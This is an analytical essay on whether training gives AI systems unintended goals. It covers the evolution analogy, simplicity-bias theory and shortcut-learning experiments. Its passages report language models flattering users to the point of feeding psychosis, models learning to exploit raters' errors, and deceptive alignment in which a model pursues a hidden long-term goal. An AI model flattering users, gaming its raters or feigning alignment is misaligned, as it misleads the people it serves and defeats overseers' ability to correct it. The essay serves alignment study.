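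Yudkowsky and Soares's main example in current AI is flattery. Language models have praised users even when the praise fed a user's psychosis, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the models have something like a basic drive to flatter, when developers wanted them to help. But the post *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* attributes the flattery to the training objective, because developers also want people to enjoy using the product. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that training often rewarded flattery. The example therefore shows that models learn what their training rewards, including things developers regret rewarding. It is weaker evidence that models acquire drives with no obvious relation to the reward, as the prediction of something "weird" and "alien" requires.

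### The analogy with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares cite human evolution as evidence that this can happen to an intelligent system. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, including copies in relatives. Biologists call this measure inclusive genetic fitness. Our ancestors survived and reproduced more if they ate high-calorie food, and sweet food was usually high in calories. People came to like sweetness for its own sake because genes that made sugar pleasant could evolve more easily than genes for both a concept of nutrition and knowledge of which foods are nutritious.

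Later, people became intelligent enough to understand nutrition and genetics, but they used their intelligence to get more of what they already liked, not to maximise their genetic fitness. They invented food sweeter than anything their ancestors could find, which is often bad for them, and contraception, which let them have sex without having children. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a difference that had been small in the training environment became a big one after "a technological upgrade".

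Gradient descent, like natural selection, adjusts a system according to how it behaves, without directly choosing what it wants. So an AI may end up wanting things that went along with reward in training, and drop the intended behaviour once it has better ways to get them. Yudkowsky stresses in *AGI Ruin* that this happened to humans even though natural selection's outer objective was simple and exact, and that human evolution is the only known case of such a process producing general intelligence.

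One case can show that something is possible, but it is little evidence of how often it happens. *Risks from Learned Optimization* uses the same example, but a footnote calls it only "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* distinguishes a weak version of the argument, in which a system's behaviour may drift by some unknown amount in new conditions, from a strong version, in which it swerves catastrophically by default. The post accepts the weak version but disputes the strong one, on the grounds that most people still want children and modern readers can follow the motives of characters in Homer. Its alternative title is *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*.

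A commenter replied that old drives can produce entirely new behaviour, such as the eradication of smallpox, which grew out of curiosity, altruism and fear of death. The author answered that people in the distant past would have understood that and even cheered it. He is probably right, but this does little to reassure developers, who are in the position of natural selection in the analogy. They care whether the system still serves the purpose they trained it for, and it could stop doing so while keeping its original drives perfectly intact.

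### Did our ancestors lack the concept?

Quintin Pope replies in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that natural selection could never have made our ancestors value genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. Language models, by contrast, learn about human values during training.

Pope also thinks the analogy compares the wrong things. Natural selection acts on the genome, which sets up a brain's learning process and its reward circuits. Each person then learns their own habits and values from scratch. Someone born today is therefore a new system trained on different data, not one that trained in the ancestral environment and then moved to a new one. People like ice cream because they eat it and their reward circuits respond. He says the lesson for AI is to avoid rewarding bad actions. He admits this isn't easy, since developers often use learned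 reward functions whose exact shape they don't know, so raters' errors are again a problem.

Yudkowsky agrees with part of the explanation. He told Alexander that ancestral humans didn't know what led to genetic fitness, and that a mutation could more easily make an animal dislike rotten food than give it a desire for fitness and the knowledge to act on it. He estimated that the human genome holds about 750 megabytes and that perhaps 7.5 of those describe how to wire a brain, which leaves little room for innate knowledge.

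But a missing concept can't be the whole explanation. People have long understood what it means to have surviving grandchildren, a good stand-in for genetic fitness. Many want grandchildren, yet few organise their lives around having as many as possible, and they often put comfort, status or curiosity first. One possible reason is that genes have no easy way to attach a desire to a concept that the brain learns only after birth. If so, the analogy is weaker for AI, because gradient descent adjusts the learned network directly. Another possible reason is that planning for grandchildren takes too much thought compared with following simpler urges, in which case the same pressure could apply to AI.

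*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* proposes dog breeding as a better comparison. Breeders choose which behaviour to select for and how the dogs live, much as developers choose a model's data and rewards. Compared with wolves, dogs have lower stress hormone levels and a stronger hormonal response to human faces, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. But the post concedes that superintelligent dogs might replace humans with ideal owners who loved them more and played with them better. Breeding for good behaviour would have worked, but the dogs' concept of an owner would have included something other than people.

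### Knowing a concept is not caring about it

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a model can predict what drunk people will say without becoming drunk, and what a friend will say without becoming friendly.

The post about dogs accepts this, and adds that a model could memorise a description of good values and still play a malicious character. But it argues that post-training can connect concepts to behaviour. Some models seem to recognise when a distressed user has an irrational belief, and respond by gently questioning it. This does connect a concept to an action, but it doesn't show whether the model is aiming at the user's welfare or at a response that raters would approve of, since both aims would lead to the same reply.

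Alexander raised a similar problem about children. When parents punish a child for stealing, the child could learn "don't steal" or "don't get caught stealing", and most people seem to learn at least some of the first lesson. He suggested that young children might be so bad at judging when they will be caught that "never steal" works better for them, and they keep the rule as they get older. Yudkowsky thought the result was largely due to innate machinery, and noted that people solve logic puzzles more easily when the puzzles are about catching cheats. If Alexander is right, the timing of training matters. A language model has already learned a lot about lies and how people detect them when post-training begins, so it may never go through a stage when simple honesty is the only policy it can manage.

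Yudkowsky and Soares think some people evolved to care about honesty because the genome is small, and a handful of genes couldn't encode a complete guide to lying. They argue that gradient descent can store vast numbers of patterns, including when lying is useful, so genuine honesty is less necessary as a shortcut. Pope sees no particular reason to expect evolution or gradient descent to favour simple functions more than the other if both train a network directly, and notes that gradient descent already has a strong simplicity bias.

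### Too simple or too complicated?

People who expect trained goals to go wrong differ on whether those goals will be too simple or too complicated. *Risks from Learned Optimization* predicts goals that are too simple, because a proxy often has a shorter description than the real target. Ngo and colleagues likewise expect some unintended goals to be learnable because they explain the rewards simply. Yudkowsky and Soares expect goals that are too complicated, with many drives that interact and conflict, as human desires do.

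Both predictions can be true if each drive is simple but there are many of them. A squirrel, for example, has a complicated set of urges, though its urge to bury nuts is simple. The predictions conflict more when applied to a single goal. "Give correct answers" is a shorter rule than "give correct answers except where raters make these mistakes". A simplicity bias would therefore favour honesty, and only the extra reward from exploiting the mistakes would favour the longer rule. Ngo and colleagues give a real case in which simplicity may have helped. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it also followed them in French, perhaps because "follow instructions" is a simpler goal than "follow instructions in English".

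In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky makes a separate claim that human values are too "weird and complicated" to teach an AI on the first try. This describes the values being taught, not the goal the AI ends up with. It best fits the prediction that AI goals will be too simple, since training would capture only part of those values. The claim does not settle how much would be lost if an AI's goal left out a small part of human values.

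In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Soares uses a parable to argue against people who find complicated AI goals reassuring because human values are complicated too. In the parable, a superintelligence destroys all life and fills the galaxies with puppet shows that satisfy drives it picked up in training. The shows are complex, since no two puppets ever say the same thing, but nobody is left to watch them.

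The difference also affects what developers should do. A stronger bias toward simplicity would probably make things worse if the main danger is a goal like "reach red things", but it would probably help if the main danger is honesty with a long list of learned exceptions.

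## What a bias toward simple functions selects

A simplicity bias can favour either the intended goal or a crude proxy, depending on the length of each one's description and the amount of data available to counteract the bias.

The description length of a function is the number of bits needed to specify it in some code, for example as a computer program. Few functions have short descriptions. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains that at most 2^*k* functions can have a description of *k* bits or fewer. For 10 bits, that limit is about a thousand functions. The length of the shortest program that produces something is its Kolmogorov complexity. No general method can calculate this, so researchers estimate it with compression software, because regular patterns compress into smaller files than irregular ones.

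### Why random parameters favour simple functions

Training usually starts from random parameters, and even then a network is much more likely to compute a given simple function than a given complicated one. Suppose someone writes a program by flipping a coin for each bit. If an output needs only 10 particular bits and the rest can be anything, it will turn up about once in 1,000 tries, while one that needs 30 will turn up about once in a billion. Similarly, many different parameter settings can make a network compute the same function, and the functions produced by the most settings tend to be simple.

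Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a limit of this kind for a broad class of rules that turn inputs into outputs. Applied to a network, it is

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

Here *P*(*f*) is the chance that random parameters produce the function *f*, and *K*(*f*) is the function's estimated complexity. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the network but not on the function. If *a* is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have. The formula sets only an upper limit, so a simple function can still be improbable.

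The proof relies on the fact that anyone who knows the rule can list every output with its probability and give the common ones short code words, as Morse code uses a single dot for E. An output that comes up once in 1,024 tries then needs a code word of about 11 bits, so no output can be both common and hard to describe. Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments*, suspects that this makes the result nearly trivial, because under any distribution, common outputs get short code words and so count as simple.

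Dingle and colleagues require the rule to be much simpler than its outputs. Otherwise, a complicated output could have a short code word only because the rule contained most of its description. They also tried a rule that broke this requirement, a random 32 × 32 matrix. Over half of the inputs led to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but these common outputs were not especially simple. A less complicated matrix did favour simple outputs, so the requirement makes a difference. Carlsmith finds the experiments more convincing than the theorem because the experiments measure simplicity without reference to how often a function appears.

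Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, ran such an experiment on a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The seven inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They drew up to 10 billion random sets of parameters and counted how often each function appeared. If all the functions were equally likely, they would almost certainly not have seen any function twice. Instead, the frequencies followed a curve on which the most common function appears about once in 89 draws. If the curve also holds for functions too rare to observe, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. All the common functions had low complexity.

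### How strong the bias has to be

Each complicated function is unlikely, but there are far more complicated functions than simple ones. The number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2^*K*. If each one has a probability of about 2^−*K*, the two effects cancel, and random parameters are about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity. Mingard, Rees and colleagues found a nearly flat distribution like this in small networks (*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, 2025). A slightly weaker bias would not offset the growing number of functions. If probability fell as 2^−0.9*K*, functions of complexity 100 would together be 256 times as likely as functions of complexity 20.

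Mingard and colleagues then weakened the bias in one type of network by widening the spread of the starting parameters. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until the networks made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than guessing. Networks with the strong bias did much better than networks with the weak one when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complicated. Even the weakly biased network gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability, but that was not enough to outweigh the number of complicated ones. Larger networks that classified handwritten digits and small photographs also did worse as the spread of their starting parameters increased.

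This weakens the argument that AI goals will be alien because most functions that fit a training set are strange. A learner without a bias would almost certainly end up with a strange function, but in these networks the low probability of each complicated function offsets the number of them. The results are less reassuring about crude proxies, because the function that the strongly biased network found most often was typically simpler than the target.

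Developers train networks with gradient descent, not random sampling. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) compared the two methods by training between 10,000 and a million networks for each test and counting how often each function appeared. Mingard and colleagues report that the two methods give roughly the same probabilities. They add that gradient descent can introduce biases of its own, and that these probably account for much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4. Their work helps explain why networks generalise at all, but it is a much less direct guide to which goal a large language model acquires.

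For many networks, "simple" also means smooth, so that a small change in the input makes little difference to the output. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) cites evidence that networks learn slow variations before rapid ones. Design choices affect how strong this preference is. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (Yu, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) found that a forecasting model reading 16 values at a time missed rapid fluctuations that a similar model reading one at a time could capture. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) made versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, less sensitive to fine detail relative to broad patterns. These versions tended to do better on unfamiliar kinds of images, while versions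 with a weaker preference for smoothness better resisted tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels. Smoothness in the raw input is a poor guide to concepts like honesty, because adding the word "not" can turn a true statement into a lie.

### Two data thresholds

The probability of a function before training does not determine what a network learns, because data can justify a longer description. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a problem of sending someone the correct labels for *N* examples in as few bits as possible. The sender first describes a model for predicting the labels, then sends whatever information the model's predictions leave out. The best model to use is

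$$\hat{p}_N = \arg\min_{p}\left[L(p) + N \cdot D(p)\right]$$

*L*(*p*) is the number of bits it takes to describe the model *p*. *D*(*p*) is the average number of extra bits per example needed to correct the model's predictions, compared with the best possible predictor. *L*(*p*) is counted once, while *D*(*p*) is counted for every example, so the total favors simple models when data are scarce and accurate ones when data are plentiful.

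Suppose a network has to tell water birds from land birds, and most of the photographs of water birds have water in the background. Checking for water is a simple shortcut that is right most of the time. The bird's shape is a more robust feature, because it works against any background, but it takes more bits to describe. As examples accumulate, so do the bits needed to encode the shortcut's mistakes, until they exceed the extra bits needed to describe the shape. Marty and colleagues call the number of examples at that point the lower threshold. It is higher when the robust feature is more complicated, and lower when the shortcut makes more mistakes.

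There can also be an upper threshold, an amount of data beyond which the network abandons the robust feature. Suppose some photographs are too blurry for shape alone to identify the bird, but subtle marks in each image reveal which photographer took it. A network that learned the marks and each photographer's habits could predict the remaining labels. Describing those cues takes many bits, but with enough examples the better predictions save more bits than the description uses. The network then relies on cues that may mean nothing in a new photographer's pictures. More data therefore makes the network more reliable when it crosses the lower threshold and less reliable when it crosses the upper one. If the cues take few enough bits to describe, the upper threshold comes before the lower one and the robust feature is never the best choice.

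Marty and colleagues tested the theory with a modified version of Colored MNIST, a standard set of coloured handwritten digits. The network had to judge whether each digit was below 5. In the first experiment, the digit's shape always gave the right answer and its colour gave it 75% of the time. Relying on colour alone would take about 0.81 excess bits per example. Networks used colour when trained on few images and shape when trained on more.

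The second experiment used images with 15% of the labels flipped, so a network using shape could be right only 85% of the time. Each image also belonged to one of two equally common groups, in which the colours had opposite meanings. A watermark, made of a column of black and white pixels at the edge of the image, identified the group, and each group had 50 different watermark patterns. A network that had memorised all 100 patterns could combine the watermark with the colour to predict every label, including the flipped ones. As the theory predicted, networks relied mainly on shape at intermediate amounts of data and switched to the watermarks when they had more.

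The researchers identified what a network was using by shuffling one feature across the test images and measuring how far accuracy fell. They then varied the reliability of the features and the number of watermarks. Networks stopped using the colour cue sooner when it was less reliable, and switched to the watermarks later when there were more of them. Across all variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

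That is a close match, although the predictions also came from training networks. To estimate a feature's description length in bits, the researchers trained fresh networks on growing sets of images in which only that feature was informative, then added up the networks' extra loss before they learned it. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network learns it quickly. The experiment therefore supports the trade-off between description length and accuracy, but it doesn't show that networks tend to learn features that are simple by some outside standard. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, and their features were easy to separate. Even so, they shifted gradually between features where the theory predicted a sharp switch, and real tasks have many overlapping features that each predict part of the answer.

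The flipped labels are a good stand-in for raters' mistakes. The digit's shape gives the correct answer, and the colour and watermark together show when the labeller got it wrong. Given enough data, networks learned to reproduce the mistakes, which is what Yudkowsky argues a system trained on human feedback would do.

### A worked example

The example below uses invented numbers to show how strongly prior learning affects which function a simplicity bias selects. Suppose a model is learning to predict which answers raters will approve. It could learn to judge answers by their honesty, which is the intended concept, or by how confident they sound, which is a proxy. Nobody has measured such quantities for a real goal.

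| What the model uses | Bits to describe it | Excess bits per example | Total bits for 10,000 examples | For 1 million | For 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 1,000 | 0.05 | 1,500 | 51,000 | 5,001,000 |
| Intended concept, learned from scratch | 20,000 | 0.001 | 20,010 | 21,000 | 120,000 |
| Pointer to a concept it already has | 200 | 0.001 | 210 | 1,200 | 100,200 |
| Pointer plus a model of raters' errors | 50,200 | 0 | 50,200 | 50,200 | 50,200 |

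If the model has to learn honesty from scratch, the concept costs 19,000 bits more than the proxy but saves 0.049 bits on every example. It becomes the better choice after

$$N = \frac{20{,}000 - 1{,}000}{0.05 - 0.001} \approx 388{,}000 \text{ examples}$$

With less data than that, the proxy gives the shorter total description. But if pretraining has already built the concept and the model needs only 200 bits to point to it, the concept takes fewer bits to describe than the proxy. It is also more accurate, so it gives the shorter total description from the first example.

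If a rule favoring honesty and a rule favoring confidence agree on every training example, they fit the data equally well. However many such examples are added, training will still select the rule with the shorter description. Developers therefore need examples on which the rules disagree, such as honest answers that express doubt.

Adding a model of the raters' errors to the pointer takes 50,000 bits and saves 0.001 bits per example, so it reduces the total only after 50 million examples. The 0.001 figure assumes that predictable errors make very little difference. In the earlier case of 1,000 judgements with 50 predictable mistakes, a model that always gave the correct judgement a 95% probability would incur about 0.29 excess bits per example, and saving those would offset the 50,000 bits after about 175,000 examples. Wentworth's hope that a model will settle on human values without learning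 how people produced the data therefore depends on training staying below this upper threshold, where modelling the errors starts to save bits overall. Better ratings would raise the threshold, while collecting more ratings of the same quality would bring the model closer to it.

### What pretraining makes cheap

This example depends mostly on the pointer. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger uses the idea in arguments about which goals are simplest. Once a model has a concept, its goal can be "go for that", without a second copy of the concept. Carlsmith uses the idea too, though he doubts that anyone should rely on it heavily. He considers a model with 2⁵⁰ concepts, roughly a million billion. Each concept could have its own 50-bit label, so an efficient pointer would need no more than 50 bits on average. He also doesn't see why a complicated concept should be harder to point to than a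 simple one. "Wabi-sabi", a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty, probably takes more of a network to represent than "pleasure" does, but a model that has both concepts might need a pointer of about the same length to pursue either.

Marty and colleagues give a similar account of why pretraining helps. A pretrained model already contains a lot of information about the world, so describing a robust solution takes less additional information, and later training can reach it with fewer examples.

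Very small changes to a pretrained model can have large effects. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze a Qwen2.5 model with 7.6 billion parameters and used reinforcement learning to train just 13 added parameters, totaling 208 bits. The model's accuracy on school-level mathematics problems rose from 76% to 91%. Training the same number of parameters to imitate correct solutions raised it only to 83%. The researchers argue that reinforcement learning did better because a solution contains many details that don't matter, while a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, all of it relevant.

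Part of this gain may come from how they ran the test, because another evaluation had put the original model at 88.2%. But in a second experiment, training 13 parameters also raised the average score across six sets of problems from 40.3% to 50.1%. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. If so, the result is less impressive as a way of teaching mathematics, but it fits the idea that later training needs to add little information when the model already has the knowledge from pretraining. The training changed how well a model used a skill, and it is still unknown whether 200 bits could change a model's goals.

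Pretraining also reduces the number of bits needed to specify proxies. If the pointer to confidence takes 100 bits and the excess bits stay the same, the proxy in the example is the better choice for about the first 2,000 examples, instead of never. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that this sort of preference can survive even when a network has learned both features. Classifiers trained on top of networks that already represented an easy feature and a hard one relied mostly on the easy one when both predicted the label equally well and very reliably.

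A feature's influence therefore depends on how easily later training can extract it, as well as on whether the network has it. Earlier work found that how easy a feature is to extract after pretraining and how much evidence for it the tuning data contain together predict how much it will influence the tuned model. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) built on that work and found the same kind of bias in reinforcement learning. Experiments on shortcuts give many examples of networks relying on the easier feature, sometimes even when it is less accurate.

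More pretraining can change which feature is easier for a network. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned versions of the language model RoBERTa on sentences that fitted two rules equally well, one about grammar and one about the surface of the text. The models preferred grammatical rules only after a large amount of pretraining. So an abstract human category can become the easier choice for a network, even though it would be more complicated for a program that started with only strings of letters.

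*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens in a very simple kind of network that gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. Training finds the solution with the lowest total penalty among those that fit the new data, and pretraining changes the penalty on each feature. If the network starts with small weights (0.01 on the paper's scale, balanced between its two layers), the paper's formula makes the penalty for using a feature at full strength about one-eighth as large when pretraining already used it at that strength. With some other starting weights, this reduction disappears, and later training proceeds as if pretraining had never happened. In the paper's experiments, the starting weights also affected how well more realistic networks generalised on images and modular arithmetic.

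Simplicity is therefore relative to what a network already represents. In theory, changing the language of a description changes its length by at most a fixed number of bits, which is negligible for long enough descriptions. But pointers are short, so a fixed difference of a few hundred bits could reverse the order of honesty and confidence in the worked example. A general rule may also take fewer bits to point to than the same rule with exceptions, which could help explain why tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in general.

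How much the length of a goal's pointer matters depends on how training favours simplicity. Carlsmith imagines a model that stores "pleasure" as its 15th concept and "wabi-sabi" as its 125,355th, so that pointers to them would take about 4 and 17 bits. He concludes that differences of this size are probably tiny compared with the capacity of a model with a trillion parameters. That is reasonable if training favours simplicity because it frees up parameters for other uses. But if the probability that training picks a goal halves with each extra bit, as it roughly does when whole functions are sampled at random, a 13-bit difference makes one goal about 8,000 times as likely as the other. The experiments on small networks don't show which account is closer to how a pretrained model acquires a goal.

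A bias toward simplicity is especially important for deceptive alignment. Almost any long-term goal could motivate the deception, so a strong enough bias would select the simplest one. Carlsmith points out that a system trained to collect gold coins might then end up wanting to maximise hydrogen in the universe, even though hydrogen never came up in training, but he finds this hard to believe. Perhaps concepts that matter in training are easier to turn into goals, but this would make the intended goal easier to acquire too.

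He also notes that the usual reason a simplicity bias works does not apply to goals. A learner that prefers simple hypotheses predicts well because the world has simple regularities. Unless some form of moral realism is true, there is no correct goal to discover in the same way, so a goal's simplicity is no evidence that it is the one developers intended.

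## When networks settle for crude proxies

Networks often learn to rely on a feature that is easy to use and usually predicts the right answer in training, even when the data also contain a more reliable one. Researchers call this kind of crude proxy a shortcut. Most of the controlled evidence comes from classifiers, which sort inputs into categories and do not pursue goals. It is therefore direct evidence about what training selects, but only indirect evidence about what a system would aim at.

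### Texture, digits and shared words

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures from 16 categories, such as a cat's outline filled with an elephant's skin, and showed them to people and networks. ImageNet is a standard collection of labelled photographs, and CNNs (convolutional neural networks) were then the usual networks for recognising images. Among answers that matched either the outline or the surface, people went by the outline 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network, did so 22.1% of the time, and three other networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

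Networks could do fairly well on ImageNet without learning shapes. A network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right category among its top five guesses for 70% of the photographs. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every training image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that surfaces no longer predicted the category. The small-patch network scored only 10% when trained and tested on these images. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images classified by outline 81% of the time, although its architecture was unchanged. It was also more accurate under most kinds of distortion absent from its training, such as added noise.

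Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested what happens when an easy feature and a hard one both predict the answer. They combined handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with small photographs from CIFAR-10, so that every picture in one class showed a zero above a car and every picture in the other showed a one above a truck. Four kinds of network learned to tell the classes apart perfectly. When the researchers shuffled the vehicles among the test pictures, the networks' outputs hardly changed, but shuffling the digits made the outputs useless for telling the classes apart. The networks had ignored the vehicles, even though a network trained on the vehicles alone was right 95.4% of the time.

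Relying mostly on the digit made sense, because it was both easier to learn and more reliable. The networks' behavior is harder to defend in a second experiment, in which Shah and colleagues made artificial data with one easy feature that predicted the label 95% of the time and many harder features that each predicted it perfectly. The networks used only the easy feature, so they were right on about 95% of new examples. When the easy feature was removed, the same kinds of network learned the harder ones perfectly. Neither combining several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed inputs solved the problem on these data sets.

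Experiments like these need features that researchers can separate cleanly. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the field has no general definition of a feature, and that earlier work therefore relied on partly artificial data.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found a similar problem in a standard language task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that models were answering yes whenever every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first. That rule works for "the judge and the lawyer slept" and "the lawyer slept", but fails for "the judge thanked the lawyer" and "the lawyer thanked the judge". They tested four models on sentence pairs designed to show whether the models were using this rule. The models were almost always right when the rule gave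 the correct answer, but when it didn't, they mostly scored below 10%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Of the 392,702 examples in the training set, 2,158 supported the word-overlap rule and only 261 contradicted it. Even those 261 were weak evidence against the rule, because in 133 of them the first sentence contained a negation and the second did not. A model could handle those 133 by keeping the rule and adding another crude one about negation.

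One of the four models was BERT, which had learned from a huge amount of text before the researchers tuned it for this task. Earlier tests suggested that BERT could tell the subject of a sentence from its object, yet it scored 0% on sentences that swapped the two. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT probably had the relevant grammar but that the tuning data had not made clear how to apply it. Of these early results, this is the closest to the worry about goals, because a broadly pretrained model probably had a suitable concept, but narrow tuning led it to rely on something cruder.

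The researchers then added 30,000 examples like those in their test to the original training set, increasing it by about 8%, and most of the models did very well. In a further experiment, they left some kinds of sentence out of the added data. BERT handled some of the missing kinds correctly, but in other cases it seems to have learned a new shortcut, that nothing follows from a sentence in the passive voice.

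### Availability and predictiveness

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictiveness, which is how often it gives the right answer, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated artificial data with two features and varied each property independently. When the features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they did so even when that feature was less predictive.

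Networks that only add up weighted inputs showed little of this bias. A single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks had more of it. Hermann and colleagues also derived an approximate rule for very wide networks with one such layer. The network is more sensitive to the shortcut, *s*, than to the more reliable feature, *c*, when

$$a_s\,\mu_s > a_c\,\mu_c, \qquad \text{where} \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \operatorname{erf}\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

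Here *a* is the strength of the feature's signal in the input, and ρ is the share of cases in which the feature alone gives the right label. The second equation converts that share into μ, which measures how far apart the feature places the two classes. μ is about 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and about 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. By this rule, the less reliable feature has more influence once its signal is about 1.24 times as strong as the other's. The rule gives the direction of the bias but not its size. In some of the experiments, the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong.

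A feature in a photograph can be highly available just because it is large. Hermann and colleagues made images containing a circle and a square, with the colour of each shape indicating the class, and a small ResNet relied more on whichever shape was bigger. They then trained networks to tell water birds from land birds against backgrounds that usually matched the type of bird. The bird itself predicted the label 99% of the time. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds in the wrong setting fell much further than it would have for a statistically ideal classifier. Enlarging the bird or removing patches or colour from the background raised accuracy on those birds.

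How well a feature predicts the label and how easily a network can extract it (its availability) are harder to separate outside such experiments. In tests reported in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut's measured availability rose as its correlation with the true label increased. A developer who sees a network using a feature may therefore not know whether it does so because the feature is predictive or because the feature is easy to extract.

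### How the texture result has held up

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, disputed what the pictures with a cat's outline measured, for two reasons. The elephant skin covered the background as well as the cat, which gave texture an advantage. People answered by clicking on icons showing the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to go by shape. For their own test, the researchers removed one kind of information from an image at a time and measured how much accuracy remained.

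A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy on images with the texture smoothed away. On images cut into a fine grid and shuffled, which destroys small local shapes, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. A ResNet-50 trained with newer methods kept 62%. So the standard network seems to have relied more on small local shapes than on texture. This changes the account of which crude feature the network used, but the network still differed from people.

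*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people often couldn't agree on which texture the original pictures contained. Their agreement score was 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with about 0.80 for a new set of cleaner images. The standard ResNet-50 had a texture score of 0.77 on the original pictures and 0.49 on the new ones, where 0.5 means no preference. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that masking the texture in the background raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on stylised images did. The contrast between 22% and 96% therefore came partly from how the researchers built the pictures.

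Newer models also rely more on shape. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) reported that its very large image model matched human use of shape and texture better than any earlier one. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested models that combine a vision network with a language model. When these models answered multiple-choice questions about the original pictures, they went by shape between about 53% and 74% of the time, well below the human rate. Rewording the prompt moved that share from 49% to 72% with little loss of accuracy. The vision networks had kept information about both shape and texture, but the language model tended to suppress one of them.

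Language may partly explain the change. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that adding language guidance during training shifted image networks from texture towards shape. But language is probably not necessary. On the cleaner images, Kim and colleagues found that OpenCLIP, which learns from captioned pictures, and DINOv2, which learns from pictures alone, both favoured shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) also reports that models trained to generate images lean towards shape much more than traditional classifiers do. A broader training task may make a network more likely to learn the features that people use.

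A strong simplicity bias also doesn't always favour the cruder cue. Chang and colleagues measured simplicity bias in image models by how many times more sensitive they were to broad patterns than to fine detail. The ratio was 3.18 for a vision transformer, a newer kind of network, and 1.59 for a ResNet-50. Gavrikov and colleagues cite earlier work which found that vision transformers also tend to rely more on shape. An object's overall shape is a broad pattern, so simplicity bias may have helped networks here to use the same feature as people.

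### Shortcuts in recent models

Models released in the past two years still use shortcuts, although often subtler ones. In *CueClash*, Dan (2026) tested whether vision-language models judge a scene by its actual layout or by how it looks in a flat picture. In one example, the question is whether a cube would fit between a cylinder and a sphere. The cube looks more than twice as wide as the gap only because it is closer to the camera, and it would fit easily. Dan balanced the questions so that the flat picture suggested the right answer exactly half the time.

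With little reasoning, GPT-5.5 answered 96% of the medium-difficulty questions correctly when the flat picture suggested the right answer and 61% when it suggested the wrong one. Across three levels of difficulty, this gap in accuracy ranged from 18 to 37 percentage points for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Without two of the five types of question, which were hard for other reasons, it ranged from 7 to 29 points. More reasoning narrowed but did not close the gap for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 on the question about fitting. When Dan instead gave the models the objects' coordinates and defined each relation exactly, they answered 99% to 100% of the questions correctly, which shows that they could reason about the relations but did not reliably work out the layout from the picture.

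This shortcut rarely fails on ordinary photographs. When Dan placed objects at random, the flat picture agreed with the true layout on 82–99% of statements for four of the five relations. The shortcut still caused errors on real photographs, where the three models did 10 to 22 points worse when the object lower in the frame was farther away. It is crude but not very alien, because people don't fully correct for perspective either. When Dan had Opus 5.5 draw an overhead map of each scene, the model corrected the depth about as much as human observers do.

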